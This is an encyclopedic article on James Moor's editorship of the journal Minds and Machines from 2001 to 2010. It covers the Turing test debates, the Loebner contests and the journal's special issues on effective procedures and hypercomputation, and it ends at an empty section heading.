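# James Moor as editor-in-chief of the journal Minds and Machines

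## Moor, the journal and the change of editor in 2001

James H. Moor (1942–2024) was an American philosopher who spent most of his career at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. Philosophers know him best as a founder of computer ethics, the study of the moral questions that computers raise. He was also editor-in-chief of *Minds and Machines*, a quarterly journal of artificial intelligence, philosophy and cognitive science, from 2001 to 2010. In those years its contributors argued over the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge machines by whether questioners can tell them from people in typed conversation. They also argued over what computers can calculate and whether software could count as a moral agent. Moor wrote a little of this work himself, and guest editors put together several entire issues, which makes his own influence on the journal harder to trace.

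### A journal for arguments

James Fetzer, a philosopher at the University of Minnesota Duluth, founded the journal and published its first issue in 1991. His *Curriculum Vitae for Computer Science, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Science* lists the features he hoped would set it apart. He encouraged authors to take strong stands on controversial questions and allowed important articles to exceed the normal length. He planned regular special issues, each on one subject. Early ones dealt with music and cognition and with defeasible reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion. He also invited critical replies to published pieces.

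Contents pages from around the change of editor support this. *Minds and Machines, Volume 11*, a listing in the online computer science bibliography dblp, includes an exchange from 2001. Mark Rollins examined the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn's theory of mental imagery in a 20-page paper in May. Kosslyn's reply came directly after it in the same issue, and Rollins responded to the reply in August. dblp's *Minds and Machines, Volume 12* lists a 57-page paper by William Rapaport on theories of meaning in the February 2002 issue.

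Moor kept the format he inherited. The website Conscious Robots reproduced a description of the journal that names "J.H. Moor" as editor, and the distinctive features it lists match Fetzer's almost word for word. The list in the journal's *Aims and scope* is also nearly the same. If Moor changed the journal's direction, he did so through the papers and special issues he accepted, without changing its stated purpose.

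Fetzer founded a scholarly society in the same year. The publisher describes *Minds and Machines* as affiliated with it, and an early volume carried a notice, *Announcing a new society Society for Machines and Mentality* (1991). According to Fetzer, the society exists to advance philosophical understanding of questions such as whether machines can think or could have minds. It held its first annual meeting in December 1991, and its meetings normally coincide with those of the American Philosophical Association's Eastern Division. Fetzer put the membership at a little over a hundred. In this small community, the same people tended to serve as authors, editors and officers.

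### Who chooses what a journal prints

An editor-in-chief is responsible for the whole journal. The editor can reject a manuscript immediately or send it to other specialists for review, then use their reports to decide whether to publish it. Associate editors may do much of this work. The editor-in-chief also decides which proposals for special issues to accept.

A guest editor runs one special issue, and typically defines its subject, finds contributors by invitation or open call, sees the papers through review and writes the preface. For example, Müller (2012), in *Introduction*, presented a special volume of *Minds and Machines* consisting of invited papers from a conference on the philosophy and theory of artificial intelligence, held in Thessaloniki in October 2011. In that case, most of the selection took place before the journal was involved, when the speakers were chosen.

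One can infer from a special issue that the editor-in-chief agreed to the subject and trusted the person in charge, but not that he picked the papers. An ordinary issue reflects his own judgement more closely, though he can still choose only among the manuscripts that authors send him.

Work can also take a long time to appear in the journal. A call for papers in *Minds and Machines*, with a deadline of May 2023, named five guest editors from the University of Amsterdam for an issue on fairness in artificial intelligence. The researchr bibliography of the journal lists an article with the same title by the same five people in the 2025 volume. If the journal moved at a similar pace in 2001, some of what appeared in Moor's first years was already under way when he took over.

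### From logic programs to computer ethics

Moor came to the philosophy of computing early. He took a degree in mathematics at Ohio State University in 1965 and a master's in philosophy at Chicago, according to Dartmouth's *Remembering James Moor, Trailblazing Scholar in the Philosophy of Computing*. He completed a doctorate in the history and philosophy of science at Indiana University in 1972, with a thesis titled *Computer Consciousness*. He joined Dartmouth that year and taught logic, the philosophy of mind and a popular course on philosophy and computers. He also co-wrote *The Logic Book* (1980), an introduction to symbolic logic that Dartmouth still uses.

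Moor came to computer ethics through programming. In *Making A Difference Award (2003)*, an interview for SIGCAS, the computers-and-society group of the Association for Computing Machinery, he recalled writing logic software for students in the early 1970s, when all of Dartmouth shared one mainframe. He realised that he could watch and record what students did without their knowing. He asked the college to require a warning whenever a program saved information about its users, and it agreed. Moor described this as the beginning of Dartmouth's first detailed code of computer ethics.

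In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that people should keep computers out of certain kinds of decision altogether. Moor took up the question in a 1979 paper, "Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?", and treated it as largely empirical. He argued that if computers turned out to decide better than people in some area, people had a moral reason to let them.

Moor then made his name with a paper in the journal *Metaphilosophy*. Computers give people new capabilities and so new choices. Often no policy covers these choices, or the existing policies seem inadequate. Moor called this gap a policy vacuum. For Moor (1985), a central task of computer ethics is to work out what individuals and society should do in such cases. He expected the gaps to keep opening because computers are "logically malleable", meaning that a programmer can shape them to do almost anything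 that one can describe as inputs, outputs and logical steps between them. Because computers have no fixed use, a society cannot write all its rules for them in advance.

Moor held that applying a moral theory to the new facts is usually not enough to fill a policy vacuum, because a conceptual vacuum tends to accompany it. People lack a settled way to describe the thing they want to regulate. His example in *What Is Computer Ethics?* is a policy for protecting computer programs. A program seems at first to be a kind of intellectual property, but then questions come up, including two that Brey (2000) picks out: what a computer program is, and whether anyone can really own one. A program resembles a text, which copyright would suit, but it also resembles an industrial process, which would point to patents. If it is fundamentally an abstract method of calculation, perhaps it belongs to nobody.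 A moral principle such as "respect other people's property" gives no guidance until someone has settled which of these descriptions to use. Moor thought that much of the important work in the field consisted of settling such conceptual questions, after which one could write a policy and defend it on ethical grounds.

The mainframe episode fits the pattern quite well. The mainframe gave Moor a power that no rule at Dartmouth covered, and before anyone could write one, somebody had to recognize that silently logging keystrokes was a matter of privacy.

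Tavani (2025), in *James Moor's Privacy Framework*, calls the 1985 article seminal and credits it with defining and shaping the young field of computer ethics. Tavani had written on privacy with Moor and is sympathetic to him, but few people in the field seem to dispute the point. More important for the journal's history, its new editor in 2001 had a reputation in ethics as well as in the debates about mind and computation that filled most of its pages.

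### The handover

How Moor got the post is unclear, but he and Fetzer had worked together before. Moor and Terrell Bynum edited a 1998 collection, *The Digital Phoenix*, to which Fetzer contributed a chapter on the dispute over whether anyone can prove a program correct. Moor had also organised a conference on the future of the Turing test at Dartmouth in 2000. Fetzer's curriculum vitae lists the year he started the journal but not the year he gave it up.

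Dartmouth dates Moor's editorship from 2001 to 2010. *James Moor (1942-2024)* (2024), an obituary on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, has the same years only because it reprints Dartmouth's notice, so it is not independent confirmation. Wheeler (2011) independently supports the end date in *Editorial*, where he wrote that the first issue of volume 21, in February 2011, marked the transition from the editorship of "James Moore" (his spelling) to his own.

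The date Moor became editor is less clear. In February 2001 the journal printed an "Editor's Note" on its first page, which dblp attributes to James H. Fetzer. The same issue contains a paper by Moor, "The Status and Future of the Turing Test". dblp also lists Fetzer as the author of an "Editorial commentary" on the first page of the February 2002 issue. The first editor's note credited to Moor appeared in August 2003, according to dblp's *Minds and Machines, Volume 13*. The publisher's record of that note, *Editor's Note* (2003), lists a single page, 337, and no author.

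The titles in these listings are equally consistent with a clean change at the start of 2001 and a longer overlap, so they don't show that the handover was slow or contested. An outgoing editor may sign a farewell, introduce a group of papers or comment on a controversy even after he has left, and a new editor doesn't have to announce himself in print. The 2001 date therefore rests on Dartmouth's notice, published after Moor's death, more than twenty years after the change. There is no particular reason to doubt it, but it would be unwise to credit Moor as editor with a given paper from 2001 or 2002 based on its date alone.

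### Other posts, prizes and what colleagues remembered

Moor took on the Society for Machines and Mentality along with the journal, and was its president from 2001 to 2003, according to Dartmouth. He then led the International Society for Ethics and Information Technology (INSEIT), which Dartmouth calls the "International Society for Ethics and Information". According to the Philosophy Documentation Center's *International Society for Ethics and Information Technology (INSEIT)*, the society promotes research and debate on the ethics of information technology and co-sponsors conferences on the subject. INSEIT's own pages disagree slightly about his term as president. *Moor James* gives 2004 to 2008, as Dartmouth does, while *Executive Board* gives 2004 to 2007 and starts his successor, Herman Tavani, in 2008. A change of president during 2008 would explain both versions.

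Moor also had ties to other journals through the same circles. INSEIT's *History* traces the plans for *Ethics and Information Technology*, which began in 1999, to a meeting at Dartmouth in the summer of 1998, during a conference that Moor chaired. He later sat on that journal's editorial board and on the board of the *Journal of Information, Communication and Ethics in Society*. According to Dartmouth, he also edited special issues of several journals, including *Ethics and Information Technology* and *Minds and Machines*. In 2006 he led a workshop at Dartmouth for the fiftieth anniversary of artificial intelligence as a field.

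Moor received several prizes during or after these years, and where the reasons are on record, they concern his scholarship, not his editing. The computing association's group gave him its Making a Difference Award in 2003, and the American Philosophical Association gave him the Barwise Prize in 2006, which Daily Nous connects with his research on computing and philosophy. He received the Weizenbaum Award in 2017. The Future of Life Award came on 9 December 2024, three months after his death, for early work on the ethics and safety of computers and artificial intelligence.

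In a comment under Moor's obituary in Daily Nous, the philosopher Vincent Müller, who had presented the 2012 special volume, called him "a gentle giant in his humility and humanity" and listed his editorship of *Minds and Machines* among his services to the community. Müller also praised him for pushing subjects that were unpopular at the time. Eric Steinhart, who met Moor at Dartmouth in 1995 while moving from computer science to philosophy, recalled two decades of Moor's mentoring. He wrote that Moor did the hard work of getting computing taken seriously when "most philosophers were extremely hostile to computers". Steinhart published in the journal in 2002 and 2003, but he did not mention the journal in his comment.

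Friends wrote these tributes in the weeks after Moor's death, so they are unlikely to be critical. Neither man describes a paper that Moor accepted or rejected, or a special issue that he sought out. The journal's own memorial pieces have a similar slant. researchr lists tributes in the second issue of 2025 by Charles Ess, John Weckert, Deborah Johnson, Tavani and others, and their titles concern his ethics, his theory of privacy and his 1979 paper on decisions. Frances Grodzinsky and Keith Miller, two computer scientists, wrote a more personal tribute. In the abstract on PhilPeople, they promise to explain why Moor was so effective at reaching scholars across disciplines, a skill that would have been useful in editing a journal that philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists all wrote for.

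## The Turing test in the journal, 2000 to 2010

In his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think, which he found too vague to discuss, with a game. A questioner exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine and has to say which is which. The machine tries to cause a mistake, while the person tries to help the questioner. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average questioner would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying the two players correctly after five minutes. He also expected that by the end of the century one could speak of machines thinking without expecting an argument.

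The 70 per cent is the questioner's success rate, so a machine has to cause mistakes only 30 per cent of the time. People often reverse the figure, as a student reporter did in The Dartmouth's *Loebner competition to test computers* (1999). The article gave the questioner a 30 per cent chance of being right, which would be a far harder target for the machine. Turing's figure was a forecast, but contest organisers later treated 30 per cent as the pass mark. His own standard was comparative, as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot points out in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*. The machine does well if questioners are wrong about it as often as they are when a man pretends to be a woman.

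### The contest at Dartmouth

The fifty years in Turing's prediction ended in 2000. "It would be interesting to see how the prediction compares with the reality," James Moor told The Dartmouth. He brought that year's Loebner Prize contest to Dartmouth as part of his three-day conference on the Turing test. Hugh Loebner, a manufacturer of portable dance floors, came up with the prize, and the first contest took place in 1991. Each year the most humanlike program won $2,000 and a bronze medal. Any program that passed the Turing test outright would win $100,000 and a gold medal.

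Six programs and four people took part in the contest, according to The Dartmouth's *College hosts computer IQ contest* (2000). Judges talked with each contestant for about fifteen minutes and ranked all ten from most to least human. Their accuracy was 91 per cent after five minutes and 93 per cent after fifteen. Asking what the letter M looks like upside down worked well. Three of the four people each struck at least one judge as a computer.

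Moor (2001), in *The Status and Future of the Turing Test*, took these results as disconfirming Turing's forecast. The gap between 91 and 70 per cent is large, but the format differed slightly from Turing's. In Turing's test, the questioner compares one person with one machine and would be right half the time by guessing. If the 91 per cent counts verdicts on single contestants, a judge who called all ten contestants computers would have scored 60 per cent.

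A bigger worry is that six entrants in a prize contest are weak evidence of what the best researchers could have built. The winner was ALICE, a program by Richard Wallace. According to Salon's *Artificial stupidity, Part 2* (2003), it matched what people typed against a very long list of stored replies and kept no memory of the conversation. Moor's second reason for his verdict partly answers this worry, since he saw no serious competitor coming from artificial intelligence research either.

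### Two issues and a book

The November 2000 issue of *Minds and Machines* was entirely about Turing and his test. dblp's *Minds and Machines, Volume 10* lists a one-page note on Turing by Moor, then five papers. The longest, *Turing Test* by Saygin, Cicekli and Akman (2000), is a 56-page history of the debate, and its archive record lists Moor as editor. He was not yet editor-in-chief by Dartmouth's dates, so he was most likely the issue's guest editor.

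Five more papers on the test, including one by Moor, followed in February 2001, in an issue that also carried reviews and replies on other subjects. There is no record of who chose the five papers, but they look like the second half of the same project. Moor treated them that way when he reprinted all ten in a book, *The Turing Test* (Moor, 2003), together with one paper from the journal's November 2001 issue and three from the *Journal of Logic, Language and Information*.

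The book shows Moor's editorial choices more clearly than the issues do. He included three papers each by critics of the test, its defenders and people proposing alternatives, and put his own among the defenders'. The critics included Sean Zdenek, who wrote about the Loebner contest. Gerald Erion's paper, one of the alternatives, was on Descartes, who thought no machine could reply sensibly to whatever anyone said to it. Moor asked in his preface whether the test should be a standard in artificial intelligence.

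### Evidence instead of a definition

Moor had worked out his own answer in "An Analysis of the Turing Test", a 1976 paper in *Philosophical Studies*. Many readers took Turing to be defining thinking operationally, so that a machine thinks if and only if its behaviour in the game matches a person's. But an intelligent being might fail because it cannot chat like a human, or because it refuses to lie when asked whether it is a machine. The definition would also count some unintelligent machines as intelligent, such as one the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which plays the game well just by looking up its replies in an enormous table.

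Moor denied that Turing was defining anything. Proudfoot, who disagrees with Moor on much else, agrees. She cites a 1952 radio broadcast in which Turing said he did not want to define thinking and that, if pressed, he could only call it a sort of buzzing in his head.

Moor proposed reading the imitation game as an inductive test, whose result supports a conclusion without guaranteeing it. If a machine passed a rigorous version, people "would have sufficient good evidence to infer that the machine was intelligent". On his 1976 account, they would be using the conversation as evidence for a hypothesis about how the machine processes information internally.

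Under Moor's proposal, a machine that fails the test may still be intelligent, and one that passes may later lose credit for intelligence if it does badly in further games or if someone opens it up and finds Block's table. A pass is strong evidence only if a machine without intelligence would be unlikely to manage it, so the proposal depends heavily on how rigorous the test is. A pass after five minutes with an inattentive judge is weak evidence, while one after hours with a suspicious expert would be much stronger.

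In his 2001 paper, Moor gave three kinds of argument for keeping the test, calling them intelligence attribution, methodological and visionary. In remarks that Salon quoted, he conceded that the test was of little use to many artificial intelligence researchers because their projects had nothing to do with conversation. But he asked how anyone could deny at least some intelligence to a computer that conversed as routinely as IBM's Deep Blue played chess, if nobody had reason to suspect trickery. He also valued the test as a distant goal for the field.

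Moor counted one of Turing's predictions, the 70 per cent figure, as disconfirmed. He counted another as confirmed, presumably the forecast about how people would talk, and a third as outstanding. The third may be a remark from the 1952 broadcast, where Turing allowed "at least" a hundred years.

Proudfoot raises three objections to Moor's inductive reading. Moor saw it as an advantage that his reading doesn't require anyone to call Block's machine, which looks up its replies in a table, intelligent. She replies that any reading has this advantage if it treats a pass as less than proof of intelligence. In her view, Turing's own answer was instead that nobody could build such a table and that a machine using one would take years to reply. She also complains that, under Moor's reading, intelligence is only whatever property success in the game happens to indicate.

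Her main objection comes from a report Turing wrote in 1948. He described an experiment in which a weak chess player faces either another weak player or a person following written rules, and may struggle to tell which. In the same passage he called intelligence an "emotional concept", one that depends partly on the observer's state of mind. If so, Proudfoot argues, there is no fact about the machine alone that the evidence could support. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science now lists Moor's view, the behaviourist view and a view like hers as the three standard accounts of why Turing turned to the game.

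This is a real problem for Moor's interpretation of Turing, but much less of a problem for the inductive test as a proposal. Someone who thinks intelligence is a fact about the machine can accept Moor's test and disagree with what Turing wrote in 1948.

### Sterrett's two tests

In *Turing's two tests for intelligence*, published in the November 2000 issue, Susan Sterrett (2000) argued that Turing had described two different tests without noticing. She started from the game on Turing's first pages, in which a man and a woman answer typed questions and the man tries to make the questioner take him for the woman. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the questioner would go wrong as often. Read literally, the machine is also trying to pass as a woman, and the test compares how often men and the machine succeed over many rounds each. Sterrett called this the Original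 Imitation Game Test. In a later passage, the machine plays against a man, and on the usual reading the questioner has to say which is the machine. She called this the Standard Turing Test.

Turing presented the two tests as equivalent. Sterrett thought the original was better, and twenty years later she restated her reasons in *The Genius of the 'Original Imitation Game' Test*. In the standard test the tasks are unequal, because the man only has to be himself while the machine has to impersonate a human. The result also depends heavily on how careful the questioner is. In the original test a careless questioner helps the men as much as the machine. The machine can also do better than the men at the same task, for example if it fooled the questioner in 3 per cent of rounds and they did so in 1 per cent.

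Sterrett's other reason is that a man posing as a woman has to notice which of his habitual answers would give him away, hold them back and invent more convincing ones. She considers this a better sign of thought than fluent small talk, much of which people produce by habit. Gender is convenient for the test but not essential. She compares the test with the American television show *To Tell the Truth*, in which two impostors and a genuine contestant all claimed the same identity. In one episode, an impostor posing as a sponge diver knew little about the work but had a good idea of what the panel would believe. When he had to name the most dangerous creature he met, he mentioned sharks and barracuda, added that nothing was really dangerous, and won three of the four panellists' votes.

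Moor defended the standard interpretation against what he called the gender interpretation, while granting that Turing had proposed several variations. Jack Copeland and Gualtiero Piccinini, who both had papers in the November issue, took the same side. Sterrett (2002) replied in *Nested algorithms and "the original imitation game test"*, which the journal printed that February. She was glad Moor had recognized that her claim was about which test is better, not about what Turing intended. But she thought his description could mislead readers about which two tests she was contrasting, and she insisted that the difference in their structure mattered philosophically.

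The two positions are largely compatible, because Moor could be right about what Turing meant and Sterrett right about which test to use. An inductive reading does not require the standard test either, since a machine that matched men at passing for women would supply evidence of intelligence too. Sterrett's test is hard to run, however, because telling a 3 per cent success rate from a 1 per cent one takes several hundred rounds with the machine and as many again with men. No contest of the period came close to that number.

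### Tricks and the Lovelace test

The first Turing paper in the February 2001 issue was more hostile. In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci argued that attempts to pass the test had sunk into shallow symbol manipulation meant to trick people, by builders who knew their programs had no minds. The three blamed the structure of the test, because builders will work on deception if the machine's job is to deceive a judge.

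The Lovelace test, an alternative to the Turing test, is named after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's planned computing engine could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. To pass, a machine must produce an output, such as a story, by a process it can repeat, so a hardware fault does not count. Its designers, or others with the same knowledge and resources, must then be unable to use its architecture, stored knowledge and core functions to explain how it produced that output.

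Moor's view offers a partial reply, since he wanted a rigorous test with no reason to suspect trickery, and programs like ALICE fall well short on both counts. Bringsjord and his co-authors could answer that a judge who sees only typed text is badly placed to rule trickery out. Moor could accept that, since he allowed later evidence to overturn a pass, and facts about how a machine works are evidence. They still differ in how they use such facts. For Moor, they help people decide how much a good performance is worth. The Lovelace test uses the designers' failure to explain the output as its criterion. The result therefore depends on who the designers are, and a machine could pass one year and fail the next because someone had worked out what it was doing.

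David Ferrucci, the third author, later led the IBM team behind Watson, a program that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. According to Sterrett, Watson's designers had noticed that over 95 per cent of correct answers on the show were titles of Wikipedia articles, and had built this into the program. Some people at IBM took the victory as a sign of more general ability, but Watson then did far less well at medical diagnosis. On Moor's approach, the win was evidence of some ability, but the fact about Wikipedia titles should have lowered everyone's estimate of how much.

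Daniel Dennett, who chaired the prize committee for three years, had wanted to reform the contest by making programs qualify before they met the judges. To qualify, they would have to handle hard pieces of language, such as pronouns and arguments with unstated premises. Dennett told Salon that he resigned after Loebner refused. Bringsjord preferred to replace the test, and he was still making the case almost two decades later in a 2020 Mind Matters podcast titled "The Turing Test is Dead. Long Live The Lovelace Test".

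### The 2008 contest

After the 2000 contest Moor said it would be "a long, long time" before a program fooled anyone in a five-minute conversation, but programs did so within eight years. Kevin Warwick organised the October 2008 Loebner Prize at the University of Reading in England. Five programs tried to pass as human, and each fooled at least one judge, as Strickland (2008) reported in *Computers Take the Turing Test for Artificial Intelligence, But Fall Short*. The best fooled three of the twelve judges, or 25 per cent, according to Smithsonian's *Man or Computer?*. Fooling one more judge would have raised its score to 33 per cent, above the supposed pass mark.

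*Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel‐paired imitation game* (Shah and Warwick 2010) evaluated almost a hundred results from the final. The preliminary round had used one-to-one conversations, a format Turing described in his 1952 broadcast. In the final, each judge questioned a person and a machine side by side, as in the 1950 paper, and no machine reached 30 per cent. Shah and Warwick did see progress in the conversations. The programs could recall things, share information and talk about personal interests, none of which early chat programs did.

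The philosopher Luciano Floridi and two colleagues had served as judges, and they wrote up the contest for *Minds and Machines*. In its subtitle, *Turing's Imitation Game* (Floridi, Taddeo and Turilli, 2009) called the test still an impossible challenge "for all machines and some judges". The organisers replied in the journal the next year that Floridi's own team belonged among those judges. The team had taken part in nine of the 96 tests in the final and had mistaken machines for people and people for machines. The organisers put its rate of correct identification at under 56 per cent, which matches five out of nine. They had a contest to defend, but they knew who had been behind each screen, so they were better placed than the judges to count the correct answers. Nine tests are too few to measure anyone's skill. Still, if attentive philosophers can do little better than a coin toss, Sterrett's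 worry about the questioner is serious.

Both papers appeared while Moor was editor. In 2013, after he left the post, he co-wrote another paper in the journal with Warwick and Huma Shah, "Some Implications of a Sample of Practical Turing Tests". It discussed six surprising conversations from more than 150 games that Warwick and Shah staged at Bletchley Park in June 2012, on the centenary of Turing's birth. The three authors stressed that attributing intelligence to another mind is subjective, which brings Moor somewhat closer to Proudfoot's view.

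### Language models

Machines have since met Turing's forecast. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran controlled tests in which each questioner held simultaneous five-minute conversations with a person and a program, then judged which was human. Questioners chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 73 per cent of its games when it had instructions to adopt a humanlike persona, and in 36 per cent when it did not. They chose ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s, in 23 per cent. The result is less secure under stricter conditions. In a three-player game with no time limit, all but one participant correctly identified an earlier model, GPT-4-Turbo. On Moor's reading, the 73 per cent is evidence of intelligence but not proof, and it has no direct bearing on consciousness. It is better evidence than anything the Loebner contests produced, because the same questioners usually recognised ELIZA as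 a program. The effect of the persona also suggests that the game measures skill at seeming human as well as any underlying general ability. Someone who followed Moor would want longer games and more expert questioners, and would also count what the models can do outside the game. Sterrett's complaint about unequal tasks looks different too, since questioners chose the machine, which only had to be mistaken for a person, more often than the real person.

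## Special issues on computation, information and science, 2001 to 2010

Guest editors put together at least a dozen issues on subjects other than the Turing test while Moor was editor. John Symons edited the first, on explanation and complexity, which appeared in November 2001. One paper used research on memory to discuss how far people can explain a complex system through its parts. The next three special issues were about the limits of computation.

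### Recipes and Turing machines

Carol Cleland, a philosopher at the University of Colorado, edited the May 2002 issue on effective procedures, according to the University at Buffalo reading list *Philosophy of Computer Science*. An effective procedure is a set of instructions that a person can follow to the end without any insight, such as the rules for long multiplication. A Turing machine is Turing's 1936 mathematical model of a computer that follows fixed rules step by step on an unlimited tape. The Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, holds that a Turing machine can calculate whatever an effective procedure can. The converse is easy to establish, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* points out, because a person could work through a Turing machine's program by hand.

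Cleland thought this picture was incomplete, because whether a procedure is effective depends on what happens when somebody follows it, and that depends on physical processes that the instructions don't determine. Someone can follow a cake recipe perfectly and still get no cake if the oven fails. Cleland (2002) concluded that Turing machines supply at best "procedure schemas", or outlines of procedures. An instruction to write a 1, for example, leaves open what physical action counts as writing it.

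Selmer Bringsjord and Michael Zenzen replied in the same issue with *Toward a formal philosophy of hypercomputation* (2002), which asks whether the cookery brand Betty Crocker had given the public an effective procedure in the computer scientist's sense. They read Cleland as answering yes and inferring that hypercomputation, the computing of functions that no Turing machine can compute, is "theoretically viable". The inference has some appeal, because if physical processes carry out part of one procedure, a process beyond the reach of any Turing machine might carry out part of another. Bringsjord and Zenzen admired Cleland's "gadfly philosophizing" but expected nothing conclusive from it without formal methods.

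One can also object that the Church-Turing thesis is about calculation. A clerk gets the same number whether writing in pencil or ink, while how a cake turns out depends on the oven. Cleland's point therefore seems to bear more on physical computers than on the thesis. She had been making it since at least 1993, when the journal printed her paper "Is the Church-Turing Thesis True?" Fetzer was editor then, so Moor did not introduce the question to the journal.

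### A machine that keeps speeding up

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives a counting argument that no Turing machine can compute most of the functions on the whole numbers. Every Turing machine has a finite list of instructions, so one can number the machines 1, 2, 3 and so on, but there are too many functions to number in this way.

The standard example of a problem no Turing machine can solve is determining whether a program will eventually halt or run forever. Suppose a Turing machine, the tester, could take any program and its input and print 1 if the program would halt and 0 if it would not. Someone could then build a second machine that takes a program's code number, runs the tester on that program with that number as its input, and loops forever if the tester prints 1 but halts if it prints 0. Given its own code number, the second machine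 halts exactly when the tester prints 0, which is supposed to mean that it won't halt. No Turing machine can therefore be a correct tester.

In *Accelerating Turing Machines*, which appeared in Cleland's issue, Jack Copeland described a machine that seems to do the job anyway. It follows a pattern from the mathematician Hermann Weyl, who in 1927 imagined a machine that takes half a minute over its first step, a quarter over its second, an eighth over its third, and so on. After n steps the machine has used 1 − 1/2ⁿ minutes, which is always less than one minute, so infinitely many steps fit into a minute. Turing never specified how long a step should take, and Copeland argued that a machine that speeds up like this is still a Turing machine.

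To test a program, the machine writes 0 on a chosen square of its tape and then simulates the program step by step. If the program halts, the machine changes the 0 to 1. After a minute, the square contains 1 if the program halts and 0 if it runs forever. A similar machine could find out whether the decimals of π contain a thousand 7s in a row.

This seems to contradict the proof, and Copeland responded by distinguishing two senses of computing. A machine computes a function internally if it halts once it has the answer. It computes the function externally if the answer is in an agreed place at an agreed time, whether or not the machine has stopped, so the user needs a clock. The proof covers only the internal sense, because the second machine has to wait for the tester to halt before doing the opposite. When the right answer is 0, Copeland's machine never halts, so the second machine could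 never take over.

Some philosophers had argued that nothing could complete infinitely many steps. In 1954 James Thomson imagined someone switching a lamp on and off infinitely many times within two minutes, at ever shorter intervals. He argued that the lamp can't be on at the end, since each time it went on it was then switched off, and that it can't be off either, since each time it went off it was then switched on. Paul Benacerraf replied in 1962 that the instructions cover only the time before the two minutes are up and so imply nothing about the lamp afterwards, and Thomson later called his own argument "worthless".

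Copeland's machine is less exposed to this problem than the lamp, because its square changes at most once, so one only has to assume that the mark stays there. Copeland also had to say where the machine's moving part ends up. For a version that prints all the digits of π on an endless tape, his answer was "Nowhere". Newton's equations allow a body whose speed grows without limit to leave the universe in a finite time. This may save the machine from contradiction, though it doesn't make it practical to build.

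The paper also took up a dispute from the February 2001 issue. In John Searle's Chinese room argument, a person who knows no Chinese follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols and produces sensible replies without understanding them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough to produce understanding. Copeland had objected that some conceivable machines take steps that no person could carry out by hand. In the paper that proposed the Lovelace test, Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci answered that the person could simply accelerate. Copeland replied that they needed to explain what happens to the person, because nobody can establish whether he understands Chinese if he has left the universe.

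### The hypercomputation issues

Copeland guest-edited the two hypercomputation issues, in November 2002 and February 2003. He opened the first with *Hypercomputation* (2002), a 42-page survey of the field and of objections to it. Like Cleland's issue, Copeland's two had origins that predated Moor's editorship. *Hypercomputation Workshop Abstracts* summarises nine talks from a meeting that Copeland (2004), in *References*, dates to 24 May 2000 at University College London. Seven of the nine talks were by people who also wrote for Cleland's issue or Copeland's two. The abstracts don't mention a plan to publish in the journal, but the contributors were clearly in contact by then.

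Copeland argued that Turing and Church had never ruled such machines out. According to Copeland and Proudfoot (2000), in *Introduction to Hypercomputation*, the two men had claimed only that a Turing machine could imitate a human being calculating by rote, and it was a "myth" that they had shown it could imitate any other machine. Turing had described one such machine in 1938, a Turing machine with an added "oracle" that supplies answers no Turing machine can work out, though he did not explain how an oracle might work.

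Several contributors explored forms of computation beyond the limits of digital computers. Tien Kieu wrote on quantum hypercomputation, and Siegelmann (2003) on neural networks. At the workshop, Siegelmann had described a network whose connection strengths are real numbers, which can have infinitely many decimal places. Such a network can compute functions that no digital computer can. She presented this as a result about what the network could compute in principle, and noted that it might be unable to learn those functions in practice.

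The logician Martin Davis became the most prominent opponent of hypercomputation. *Practical Intractability* (2012), also a critique of the field, calls his critique the best known. He had helped to prove that no Turing machine can solve Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a general way to tell whether certain equations have whole-number solutions. He objected that schemes like the neural network can produce non-computable results only if people first put something non-computable into them.

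Davis (2004), in *reply to Toby Ord re hypercomputation*, gave two more general arguments on a mailing list for the foundations of mathematics. He accepted that the universe might allow hypercomputation, but argued that Turing's model covers every device people could build under the laws of physics as they understand them. Going beyond it would therefore take an "astounding" discovery, such as finding that infinite time might pass near certain black holes while an observer elsewhere waited for only a finite time. He argued that the burden of proof was on proponents of hypercomputation until such a discovery was made.

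Davis's second argument, in *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*, is that observers could not confirm from a machine's output that it is a hypercomputer. He imagined engineers unveiling the first one, which prints an endless sequence of numbers that they guarantee no Turing machine could produce. Spectators will only ever see finitely many of the numbers, and any finite list is also the start of some sequence that an ordinary computer can produce.

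Ord (2004), in *reply to Toby Ord re hypercomputation*, thought this proved too much, since people also see only finitely many outputs from ordinary computers and still believe that those compute the functions they are supposed to. He thought the difficulty was that nobody can trace a hypercomputer's calculation by hand, as somebody can with an ordinary computer's. He agreed that this was a serious problem, though perhaps not a fatal one.

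Ord's version seems right. If the halting tester prints 1, for example, someone can in principle run the program and watch it halt. If it prints 0, waiting might refute the answer but will never confirm it. A long run of correct answers on programs that mathematicians had settled independently would still be evidence that the tester works, just as passing Moor's version of the Turing test would be evidence of intelligence. Davis had a good reason to distrust any guarantee from the engineers, but he did not show that nobody could ever have grounds to believe them.

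Critics also asked what would count as a computer. Gualtiero Piccinini, who wrote on Turing in the February 2003 issue, later argued in *Deflating Hypercomputation* that an observer must be able to use a computing device to get the values of a function, and that none of the recent proposals meets this condition. Vincent Müller answered Copeland in *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* and concluded that computers of this kind are impossible in the actual world. Barry Cooper took the other side in *Definability as Hypercomputational Effect*, writing that Davis's position had become hard to maintain. He quoted a remark that proofs that hypercomputation is logically impossible may be like such proofs about fairies. The remark is a fair criticism of anyone who claims logical impossibility, but Davis did not make that claim.

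The argument continued outside the special issues with Paolo Cotogno's "A Brief Critique of Pure Hypercomputation", which the journal published in August 2009 (dblp, *Minds and Machines, Volume 19*).

### Does information have to be true?

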